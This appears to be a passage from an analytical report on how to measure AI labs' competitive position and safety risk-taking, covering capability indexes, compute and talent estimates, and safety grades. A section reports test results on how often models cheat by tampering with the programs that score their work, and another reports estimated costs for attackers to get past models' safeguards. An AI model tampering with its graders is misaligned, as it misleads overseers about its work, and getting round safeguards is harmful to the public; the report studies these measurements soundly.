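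Anthropic can be behind or ahead depending on which skill is measured. Converted to months at 1.18 points a month, Claude Fable 5.1's scores put Anthropic 1.7 months behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the general index, but 2.5 months ahead on software engineering alone. If Anthropic's managers and customers care mostly about software, the general index makes the lab look further behind than it feels to them. Because Anthropic also has the best safety grade, this error would make a careful lab look like more of a laggard and hide part of any link between lagging and risk.

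Open-weight models may instead look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI warns that their developers seem to tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks. DeepSeek and Mistral, two of the three labs with failing safety grades, release open-weight models. Understating these labs' lag would exaggerate the effect of each month behind, as inflated leaderboard scores would.

Other indexes can give very different lags. scaling01 also calculated Kimi K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks, and found the model 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. A test of the hypothesis should therefore report its result on at least two indexes.

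### Models that outsiders can't test

Labs don't release everything they build, and Epoch AI gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons for this. Epoch AI also can't score a model that too few people have tested.

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how large the resulting error can be. Anthropic's staff gained access to a version of it on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic gave it to selected outside organisations through Project Glasswing, but not to the public. Epoch AI has no general score for it. scaling01 estimated a score of 161 (90% range 158 to 166) by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index.

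Anthropic's best public model on 7 April was Claude Opus 4.6, with 155.0 points, which put the lab 3.8 months behind the trend line. Including Mythos Preview would have put it 1.3 months ahead. The choice of which models to count therefore changed the result by five months, and even the low end of the estimated range would have cut the lag by two and a half months. The difference lasted until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June.

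The unreleased part of the frontier may have been larger by the end of the year. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Outsiders can't tell how much these models change the labs' ranking, because other labs may also be holding models back.

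When a lab holds a model back out of caution, it looks further behind than it is. This usually biases the results against the hypothesis and could hide a real tendency for lagging labs to take more risk. Suppose two labs are equally capable, but the more careful one keeps its best model private for five months. It scores 2 on a ten-point scale of risk, and the other lab scores 4. A researcher who looked only at released models would place the careful lab five months behind and might conclude that each month of lag lowers risk by 0.4 points. Following one lab over time has the same problem, because the lab would seem to fall behind in the months when it was most careful.

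The error can also exaggerate the effect, if a lab with a large lead keeps its best model private. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and scores 2 for risk, while its rival scores 5. The true difference is half a point per month of lag. If the leader appears only one month ahead because its best model is private, the estimate rises to three points per month. This could describe Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, if their private models are as strong as Axios reported and their rivals have nothing similar.

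When a leading developer holds a model back, every rival's measured lag also shrinks, because the rivals are being compared with a weaker frontier. scaling01 suspects this is the main reason Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up. If the leaders later released their private models, the rivals' measured lags would jump in a single day, even though nothing had changed at the rivals.

A researcher could correct part of this error by dating models from when a lab's staff first used them. Anthropic's documentation gave such a date for Mythos Preview, but most other models have no comparable record. Correcting the dates only for labs that publish them would move the more open labs closer to the frontier. Since openness counts towards a lab's safety grade, the correction would itself create a link between position and safety.

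## Do computing power and talent flows measure position or its causes?

A lab can keep its best model private, but it can't easily hide a large data centre or the departure of a famous researcher. Computing power and staff moves could therefore show where labs stand when leaderboards and capability indexes can't. However, they are also causes and effects of race position, because labs need computing power and talent to build strong models, and a lab that is ahead finds it easier to get more of both.

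### What counts as a lab's computing power

People who compare labs' computing power, or compute, may mean the compute that went into one model, all the chips a lab can use, or a lab's share of the compute that all labs use for research.

The compute used in a single training run reflects only a small part of a lab's work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. A single run's compute can also be a misleading measure of a lab's position. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model, according to Epoch AI. Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025 was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which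 it never released.

A lab's total stock is every AI chip it can use, owned or rented. Labs use some of these chips to answer customers' requests, so a lab with a popular product needs a larger stock even if it does no more research than its rivals.

Research compute is more relevant to the race than total compute, but few labs disclose it. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so about 60% went to research. If each lab divided its chips the way it divided its spending, OpenAI had 59% of the two labs' total compute but 55% of their research compute. Google and Meta don't publish this split, so a comparison of all the leading labs has to use total compute.

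### How many chips does each lab use?

The most recent estimates, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover five American labs up to the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and a chip that can do twice as many 8-bit calculations per second counts as two. A lab's share is then:

share = the lab's compute / total compute of the labs compared

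The table gives the estimates in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Share, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% |
| Meta | 248 | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% |
| xAI | 203 | 615 | 551–700 | 10% |

Labs rarely say exactly which chips they have, so Epoch AI had to use a different method for almost every lab. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips, using Nvidia's sales to estimate the mix companies were installing at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gave 1.64 million chips, only 6% below the first estimate. For xAI, Epoch AI combined statements in SpaceX's share-sale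 documents with estimates of data-centre capacity based partly on satellite images. The interval for xAI is narrow, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a slightly different median of 635,000.

The Anthropic figure starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill, at 42% of OpenAI's, suggests an even lower figure. If Anthropic's chip stock were in the same proportion, it would be about 730,000, below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Epoch AI suggests that the bill may be low because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

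For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how the parent company divides its chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that 69% of them were running and that DeepMind used 46% of those, which gives 1.58 million. But DeepMind's share could have been anywhere from a third to two thirds. Meta also uses AI chips to choose which posts and adverts people see on its social networks, and Epoch AI describes its own estimate of the lab's share as "vibe-sy".

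These errors are large enough to change the order. If the errors for OpenAI and DeepMind are independent, there is about a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. An error in one lab's estimate also changes every other lab's share, because it changes the total. With the estimate of OpenAI's own chips held fixed, its share was 25% if DeepMind's stock was at the top of its interval and 31% if it was at the bottom.

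The estimates also leave out four of the nine labs with safety grades (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral), including two of the three that failed.

### Chips that one lab owns and another uses

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis that xAI had been using. The data centre contains more than 220,000 chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Epoch AI counts them as about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

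If we apply this deal to the end-2025 figures, xAI has 10% of the five labs' compute and Anthropic has 19% when Colossus 1 is counted toward its owner, but xAI has about 5% and Anthropic has 24% when it is counted toward its user.

Assigning every chip to its owner changes the shares far more. Google would have about 63% of the total, Meta 29% and SpaceX 7%. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the most capable models, would have almost nothing because they own very few of the chips they use.

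In a study of the race, it makes more sense to count chips toward the lab that uses them than toward their owner, since a lab can train a model on rented chips but not on chips that its parent company has rented to a rival. However, a lab that rents its chips has a less secure position. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take back its compute if a customer's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. A rival could therefore reduce Anthropic's share of compute at short notice and give safety as the reason.

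The deal may have had little effect on either lab's research. Tom's Hardware reported that Colossus 1's mixture of chip types made it inefficient for training xAI's models, and that Anthropic was using it to serve customers. xAI kept the newer Colossus 2, which was still growing. In mid-2026 xAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, well above its total at the end of 2025, and in August it caught up with OpenAI on the Intelligence Index. The rental therefore didn't mean that xAI was dropping out of the race, at least that summer.

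### Rich in chips but behind, short of chips but close

Meta and Anthropic probably had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, since their intervals mostly overlap. But by August 2026, Anthropic was 1.3 months behind the ECI trend line and Meta 8.2 months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the developers with the most compute don't necessarily have the best models.

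DeepSeek is the reverse case. Its best model in August scored 154.4 on the ECI, and Meta's scored 154.3. Epoch AI believes the five labs in its table had more compute than any others, so DeepSeek presumably had less than xAI, which had less than Meta. Z.ai, the other Chinese lab for which good figures exist, spent $216 million on rented research compute in the year to June 2025, about 1/23 of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Z.ai's true spending was somewhat higher, since this figure leaves out the servers it owns. In August 2026, Z.ai was about eight months further behind the trend line than OpenAI.

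A follower may need less compute because the leader has already run the experiments that failed. It can read the leader's papers, train on the answers from the leader's models, or save effort by knowing that something is possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should then use a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax, another Chinese lab, fits this prediction, with 22.6% going to final runs compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it, at 12.3%, and MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its Hailuo video models. The idea remains plausible but unproven, because the data cover only three labs and the margins of error are wide.

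Measuring position by compute instead of capability could change the result of a test of whether lagging developers take more safety risk. Meta and DeepSeek were equally far behind on the ECI, which measures capability, but Meta came fourth in the safety index while DeepSeek failed. This is evidence that something other than position affects safety. If a researcher used compute instead, Meta would be well ahead of DeepSeek, and the same grades would appear to support the hypothesis.

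### Compute, money and size

Compute shares overlap with the rival explanations that a study needs to rule out. The share of chips that a lab or its parent owns mostly reflects how the lab is funded. Epoch AI calculated that five large technology companies, including Google and Meta, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Of the five labs in the table, the three with a parent company can use their parents' large fleets of chips, while the other two rent nearly all of their compute. A study that measured position by ownership could therefore hardly distinguish the effect of being ahead from the effect of having a rich parent.

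The share of chips that a lab uses overlaps with size instead, since compute is the largest cost of running a leading lab. Anthropic's came to about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Suppose three labs have the following figures:

| Lab | Compute share | Staff | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 6,000 | 2 |
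| B | 15% | 3,000 | 3.5 |
| C | 5% | 1,000 | 4.5 |

Two explanations fit the table perfectly. Each ten points of compute share may lower risk by one point, or compute share may have no effect and each extra 2,000 staff may lower risk by one point because larger labs can do more testing. In real labs, compute share and staff numbers don't rise together this exactly, but with five labs, the small differences may be no larger than the errors in the compute estimates.

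A lab's position also affects its compute, because a lab whose models are in demand has more revenue to spend on chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but that revenue and usage in the first quarter had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold. Anthropic ran short of chips and had to limit how much customers could use its models, so it rented Colossus 1 to meet the demand. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If a lab that falls behind loses customers and then compute, compute is a mediator, and holding it constant would hide part of the effect of falling behind.

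### Forecasting with compute

Compute is more promising as a forecast, because companies order chips and build data centres long before the models trained on them come out. In a rough test on the five labs, the rank correlation between their compute at the end of 2025 and their ECI trend-line positions on 1 August 2026 is 0.7, where 1 would mean identical orders. For compute at the end of 2024, it is only 0.3. A random order of five labs would score at least 0.7 about 12% of the time, so even the better result could easily be luck.

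Anthropic accounts for most of the earlier failure. At the end of 2024 it ranked fourth of the five developers in compute, with about half as much as OpenAI, but 19 months later it ranked first in capability. Its compute grew almost sixfold over 2025.

Contracts let researchers look further ahead. Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the company's compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic had made purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion by the autumn. These sums show how much the labs expect to grow, but not whether they will use the chips well or be able to pay for them.

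Unlike public capability scores, compute doesn't immediately make a lab look further behind when it holds back a model for safety reasons, because the lab keeps its chips. The delay could still lower the lab's measured position later if it loses sales and can't afford as many chips the following year.

### Counting people who move

Chips are little use without people who know how to train models on them. A lab's net flow with a rival is the number of people who arrive from the rival minus the number who leave for it. Retention is the share of people hired in a given period who are still at the lab after a fixed time.

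The best-known figures for 2025 come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that uses job-history data to help the start-ups it funds find staff. SignalFire (2025) says its database covers more than 650 million people. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way (Fortune, 2025). For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

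Retention differed less. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic only started in 2021, so its figure includes some of its earliest employees, who may have been unusually committed.

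SignalFire (2026) gives no flows between labs, and it leaves Meta out of its comparison of AI labs because the professional network LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately. The best recent numbers come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports the following results:

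| Lab | Joiners per leaver | Period | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | about 12 | second quarter of 2023 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

### Dividing by headcount

A raw ratio of moves between two labs can favour the lab that people are more likely to leave. Suppose a large lab has 6,000 engineers and a small one has 500. In a year, 60 engineers move from the large lab to the small one and 15 move the other way, a ratio of 4 to 1 in the small lab's favour. But the 60 are 1% of the large lab's engineers, while the 15 are 3% of the small lab's. An engineer at the small lab was therefore three times as likely to move to the large lab as an engineer at the large lab was to move to the small one.

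If SignalFire's ratios are raw counts of moves, dividing by headcount would reverse Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI only if OpenAI had more than eight times as many engineers as Anthropic, and its advantage over DeepMind only if DeepMind had more than about 11 times as many. The adjustment could still shrink both advantages a great deal. SignalFire said some of the movement was unsurprising given DeepMind's larger and longer-serving staff.

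Fast growth has a similar effect on the number of joiners per leaver. If a lab's staff grow by a fraction *g* in a year and a fraction *d* of its starting staff leave, then:

joiners per leaver = 1 + *g*/*d*

If two labs each lose 10% of their staff, one that grows by 27% makes 3.7 hires per departure and one that grows by 152% makes 16.2. Faster growth alone could explain most of the gap between Anthropic's ratio of 22 and DeepMind's latest ratio of about 2, even if people at both labs were equally likely to leave. The ratios and growth rates imply that about 7% of Anthropic's starting staff left in a year, compared with about 21% of OpenAI's. These estimates are approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years. Anthropic does seem to keep its staff better than OpenAI, but their departure rates differ by a factor of about three, while their ratios in the table differ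 by a factor of almost four.

Percentages can also make a gain look like a loss. DeepMind was probably gaining specialists in language and multimodal models, though more slowly than it gained other staff. Zeki reported a net loss of these specialists because they made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind had about two joiners per leaver, so for every 100 departures, about 19 of these specialists left and about 31 joined.

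### Meta buys its way back

A lab can attract people because it is behind. According to OODA Loop, in the summer of 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often personally made offers to leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Meta also spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's largest offers, saying this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached.

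A measure that treats new hires as a sign of leading would have ranked Meta higher just when it was most worried about falling behind. Meta returned to fourth place on the Intelligence Index the next April, so the hiring may have helped, but Meta was still well behind the ECI trend line in August.

Few labs could afford to do the same, so talent flows partly measure funding, as compute does. Talent flows also depend on the stock a lab can offer. DeepMind staff told Nolan that one reason for leaving was the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public, which Google couldn't offer. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and can no longer offer it either, so its recruiting advantage could shrink without any change in its position in the race.

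### People who leave over safety

Some researchers leave a lab because they think it is careless. This makes talent flows a poor measure of position in a study of safety, since a lab's approach to safety affects who leaves.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. He wrote publicly that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, made the same move that August to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He said that a lack of support for this work at OpenAI was not the reason. Both moves count equally in the flow from OpenAI to Anthropic, although only Leike's was a protest. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, but a count of moves between labs would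 leave him out because he didn't join another one.

Such departures could create false evidence for the hypothesis. For example, imagine two equally capable labs with 1,000 researchers each, where 20 people move in each direction in a normal year. One lab then shortens its safety tests, and 20 more of its researchers leave for the other lab as a result. The flow is now 40 to 20, so the lab that shortened its tests appears to be losing the race. Someone who measured position by talent flows would wrongly conclude that falling behind had made it careless.

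The bias can also run the other way. Safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*, even though those two labs have the best safety grades. A lab that employs more people who worry about AI has more people who might resign over it, so a lab that never built a safety team would look stable.

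Leaving safety researchers out of the count would solve only part of the problem. Engineers outside safety may also object to a release, and many people who change jobs never say why.

### What insiders expect

Researchers inside a lab know about models that outsiders can't test, so their decisions to leave may contain information that public scores don't. Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that frustration with Google's place in the AI race was one reason people were leaving. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI were clearly ahead of DeepMind at the time. The other 40% went elsewhere, including to new companies. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and three well-known colleagues left to start one.

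Insiders can also be wrong, or leave for reasons that have little to do with the race. By November Google had reached 60 points on the Intelligence Index, only two behind OpenAI. The people who left that summer may have done much of the work on its new model, in which case the effect of losing them will take longer to appear.

Departures are still useful evidence of how a lab's position looks from inside, which matters if managers cut corners because they believe they are behind. A researcher would need to know why people left as well as where they went. A departure would count towards the lab's perceived position if the person left because they thought the lab was losing, towards its safety risk-taking if they left because they thought it was dangerous, and towards both only if they gave both reasons.

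## How can a lab's safety risk-taking be scored?

Researchers have scored how much safety risk labs take by asking experts to grade them, rating their promises and written policies, testing their models, and recording what they did around each release. None of these methods shows directly that a lab accepted more risk of harm to move faster. A lab can also score badly because it publishes little, has few safety staff, lets anyone download its models, or disagrees with the graders about which dangers are real.

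### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute gave seven reviewers evidence on 37 indicators in six domains for the July 2026 edition of its index. Risk assessment covers the tests a lab runs before release. Current harms covers results on safety tests, serious incidents and military use. The safety frameworks domain covers a lab's published plans for handling severe risks, and existential safety covers the lab's preparation for AI that could match or exceed people. The other two domains are governance and information sharing.

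Reviewers give each lab a letter grade in the domains they know about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counts. The letters convert to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

| Lab | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
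|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 | No |

The scores are more informative than the letter grades or ranks. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in 2026 because its score changed by 0.03 points. In winter 2025, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, so the order of those five labs meant little. xAI's later drop of 0.52 points is much larger than that gap.

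Even a large change in a lab's score may not reflect a change in its behaviour. DeepSeek's score almost tripled between the summer and winter 2025 editions, then fell by more than half. Z.ai's score rose by 0.50 in the winter edition. In the summer, the Future of Life Institute had warned that it was judging Chinese labs by norms of self-governance and disclosure that are less common in Chinese companies. By winter, the panel had grown from six reviewers to eight, and the institute reported that they had commended several practices that Chinese law requires. Part of both rises may reflect a change in how the panel judged Chinese labs.

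### What silence does to a grade

The institute also sends each lab a survey. In 2026, four of the nine labs didn't answer it, and those four ranked lowest. Labs that care about safety may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a lab's grade, because it gives reviewers evidence they couldn't find elsewhere and because taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. A lab that doesn't answer may have poor safety practices, or it may just distrust outside reviewers.

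xAI and Meta swapped roles between the last two editions. xAI answered in winter 2025 but not in 2026, and Meta did the reverse. xAI's largest falls were in information sharing, from C to D, and governance, from D to F. Those are the domains where silence should cost most, since 16 of the survey's 35 questions are about policies for whistleblowers. Meta's grades rose in four domains, but fell from D+ to D- in current harms, the domain that depends most on test results and incidents. Meta became better documented, in other words, without evidence that its models became safer.

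Survey participation can't explain every fall in score, because DeepSeek didn't answer the survey either time and its score fell slightly more than xAI's. The institute also added incidents and military use to the current-harms domain in 2026, which may have lowered Meta's grade there. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

Some indicators measure beliefs, such as whether a lab's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and whether the lab endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A lab gets a lower grade if its leaders doubt these dangers, even if it tests its models thoroughly. The safety score therefore partly reflects a lab's founding culture. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute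 has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. A panel with other views might have ranked the labs differently.

Race position also affects which labs the institute grades. It chooses them partly by their rank on Arena, the voting leaderboard. It kept DeepSeek for one more round in the 2026 edition, although the lab had no model near the top at the time of selection. A lab that falls far enough behind can therefore drop out of the data just when its behaviour would be most useful for testing the hypothesis.

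### Promises and published policies

Scoring whether a company kept specific promises takes less judgment than grading the whole company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting models' limits. The paper splits the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them using evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Meta scored 66.7%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The average was 53%.

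Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI led Anthropic by a single answer. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the answers, even though the questions were yes-or-no. Four questions were about marking or identifying AI-generated images and sound, and many companies satisfied them automatically because they made neither. Those four questions are worth 13.3 points, as many as Apple earned in total.

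Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, so a company with good private practices could score zero on this test. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some may have weak security, but others may have kept quiet because describing their defences would help thieves. Only four of the nine labs in the safety index made these promises, so the study can't compare leaders with most of the labs behind them.

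*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the written safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They included whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept and whether someone independent of the company checks its decisions. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

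| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | NVIDIA | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, ranked third with a framework that SaferAI, which produced the ratings, had helped write. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind, the reverse of their order in the Future of Life Institute's index. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments to identify how its models could cause harm and to monitor them after release, while DeepMind's framework left more to the company's discretion.

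Rating only frameworks makes it fairer to compare labs with different numbers of staff, because large companies publish more research and technical documents and would benefit from a rating that counted everything. But a company can ignore a strict framework or be more careful than a loose one requires. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less even if their safety practices stay the same.

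Frameworks also change. Anthropic's 34% applies to a version that it replaced in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers want the company to reverse the new version's weaker commitments on pausing. A low rating can also hide differences in substance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies, including xAI, that set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight, not including xAI, that set conditions for halting its development.

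### Tests of models

A test of a finished model doesn't depend on what its developer chooses to disclose. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI compared the safeguards on four models by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

| Model | Estimated cost to an attacker |
|---|---|
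| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 |

For cyber attacks alone, the figure for Grok 4.5 was $24. FAR.AI didn't defeat the two strongest models, so their figures are lower limits for the attacks it tried and don't prove that the models are secure.

Google DeepMind comes third in the institute's index, far ahead of xAI, but its safeguards were much closer to xAI's than to OpenAI's. The best safeguards in the test took more than a year of steady investment, so a small lab might have weak ones because it lacks staff, but that is hard to argue for Google. FAR.AI also says that other developers already use defences against every weakness it found. Weak safeguards on a well-funded lab's model are therefore fairly good evidence that its managers prioritised other work, but not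 that they did so because the lab was behind.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader Safety Index on 1 December. It combines five evaluations and had scores for 56 models at launch. A model that refused every request would be safe but useless, so the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is more often a matter of judgment. A lab would therefore score badly if its model answered dangerous questions, but not for rushing its tests for manipulation.

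A lab's score on model tests also depends on which of its models is tested. One test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6%, and Gemini 4 Neon, whose report is dated six days later, cheated in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's figure could therefore range from 8% to 63% depending on the model chosen, so researchers should fix the rule for choosing a model before they look at the results. The lab's most capable released model is a sensible choice, because it also determines the lab's race position.

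Cheating may also reflect a lab's training methods more than its willingness to take risks. A lab could work carefully and still fail to stop its model from cheating. Releasing the model anyway would be taking a risk if the lab knew about the problem, but the test result doesn't show whether the lab knew.

### Models that anyone can download

When a lab releases a model's weights, other people can run it without the lab's filters and retrain it to remove its refusals. Artificial Analysis therefore tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open-weight models itself without separate safety filters. Testing open models this way is realistic, since a criminal wouldn't install the filters. But an open and a closed model with identical training can get different scores as a result.

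Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in a new comparison of how models behave as agents. Mistral told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's approach penalises open developers like itself. It argued that businesses can add the controls they need and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies. This defence is reasonable when a bank adapts a model for its own staff, but it doesn't address people who want a model without controls.

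Open-weight models vary widely in safety, so open release alone doesn't determine how safe a model is. In December 2026 Arena gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests, five times each, in a sealed test environment. According to Ifeng, a Chinese news site, the share of runs in which a model complied ranged from 3.6% for a model from the American company Thinking Machines to 44.2% for one from MiniMax. Developers of open models evidently have a lot of control over how their models behave at release.

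Comparing open models only with other open models would remove the difference in testing conditions, but it could also hide part of the effect of race position. If a lab releases its weights to win users because it is behind, the release is one way that falling behind increases its risk-taking.

### Meta and Alibaba change places

Which of Meta and Alibaba looks safer depends on whether the measure relies more on documents or on model behaviour. Stanford's HELM AIR, the benchmark in the last row of the table, tests models against rules drawn from government regulations and company policies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed each lab's results on this benchmark.

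| Measure | Meta | Alibaba | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index score, summer 2026 | 1.32 | 0.87 | Meta |
| Governance, summer 2026 | D+ | D- | Meta |
| Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | C- | D- | Meta |
| Current harms, summer 2026 | D- | C- | Alibaba |
| HELM AIR, 2025 (maximum 1) | 0.71 | 0.79 | Alibaba |

Meta has published a safety framework and answered the 2026 survey, while Alibaba has done neither. But Alibaba's model scored higher than Meta's on the HELM AIR benchmark, and higher than Google DeepMind's, which scored 0.74. Neither open release nor funding can explain the reversal, because both labs' entries were open-weight models and both labs belong to large companies with other businesses. The two were also about equally far behind in August 2026, at 8.2 and 8.9 months on the trend line. Meta would therefore appear more cautious than Alibaba in a study that used the overall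 index, but less cautious in one that used the benchmark.

### Late and missing reports

Records of what labs do around a release fit the definition of risk-taking most closely, because they cover specific decisions on specific dates. It is easiest to check whether a lab published a safety report, often called a model card or system card, when it released a model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. People outside the company could use the model during those weeks, so calling it experimental didn't remove the risk. But if Google had done the tests, the delay was a failure to disclose them rather than to run them.

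xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it had committed to sharing the results of its evaluations. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said at the time that the lab had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the release. That supports the claim that it had done some testing, but other evidence is less favourable. xAI's draft framework had set limits for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits for cyber attacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

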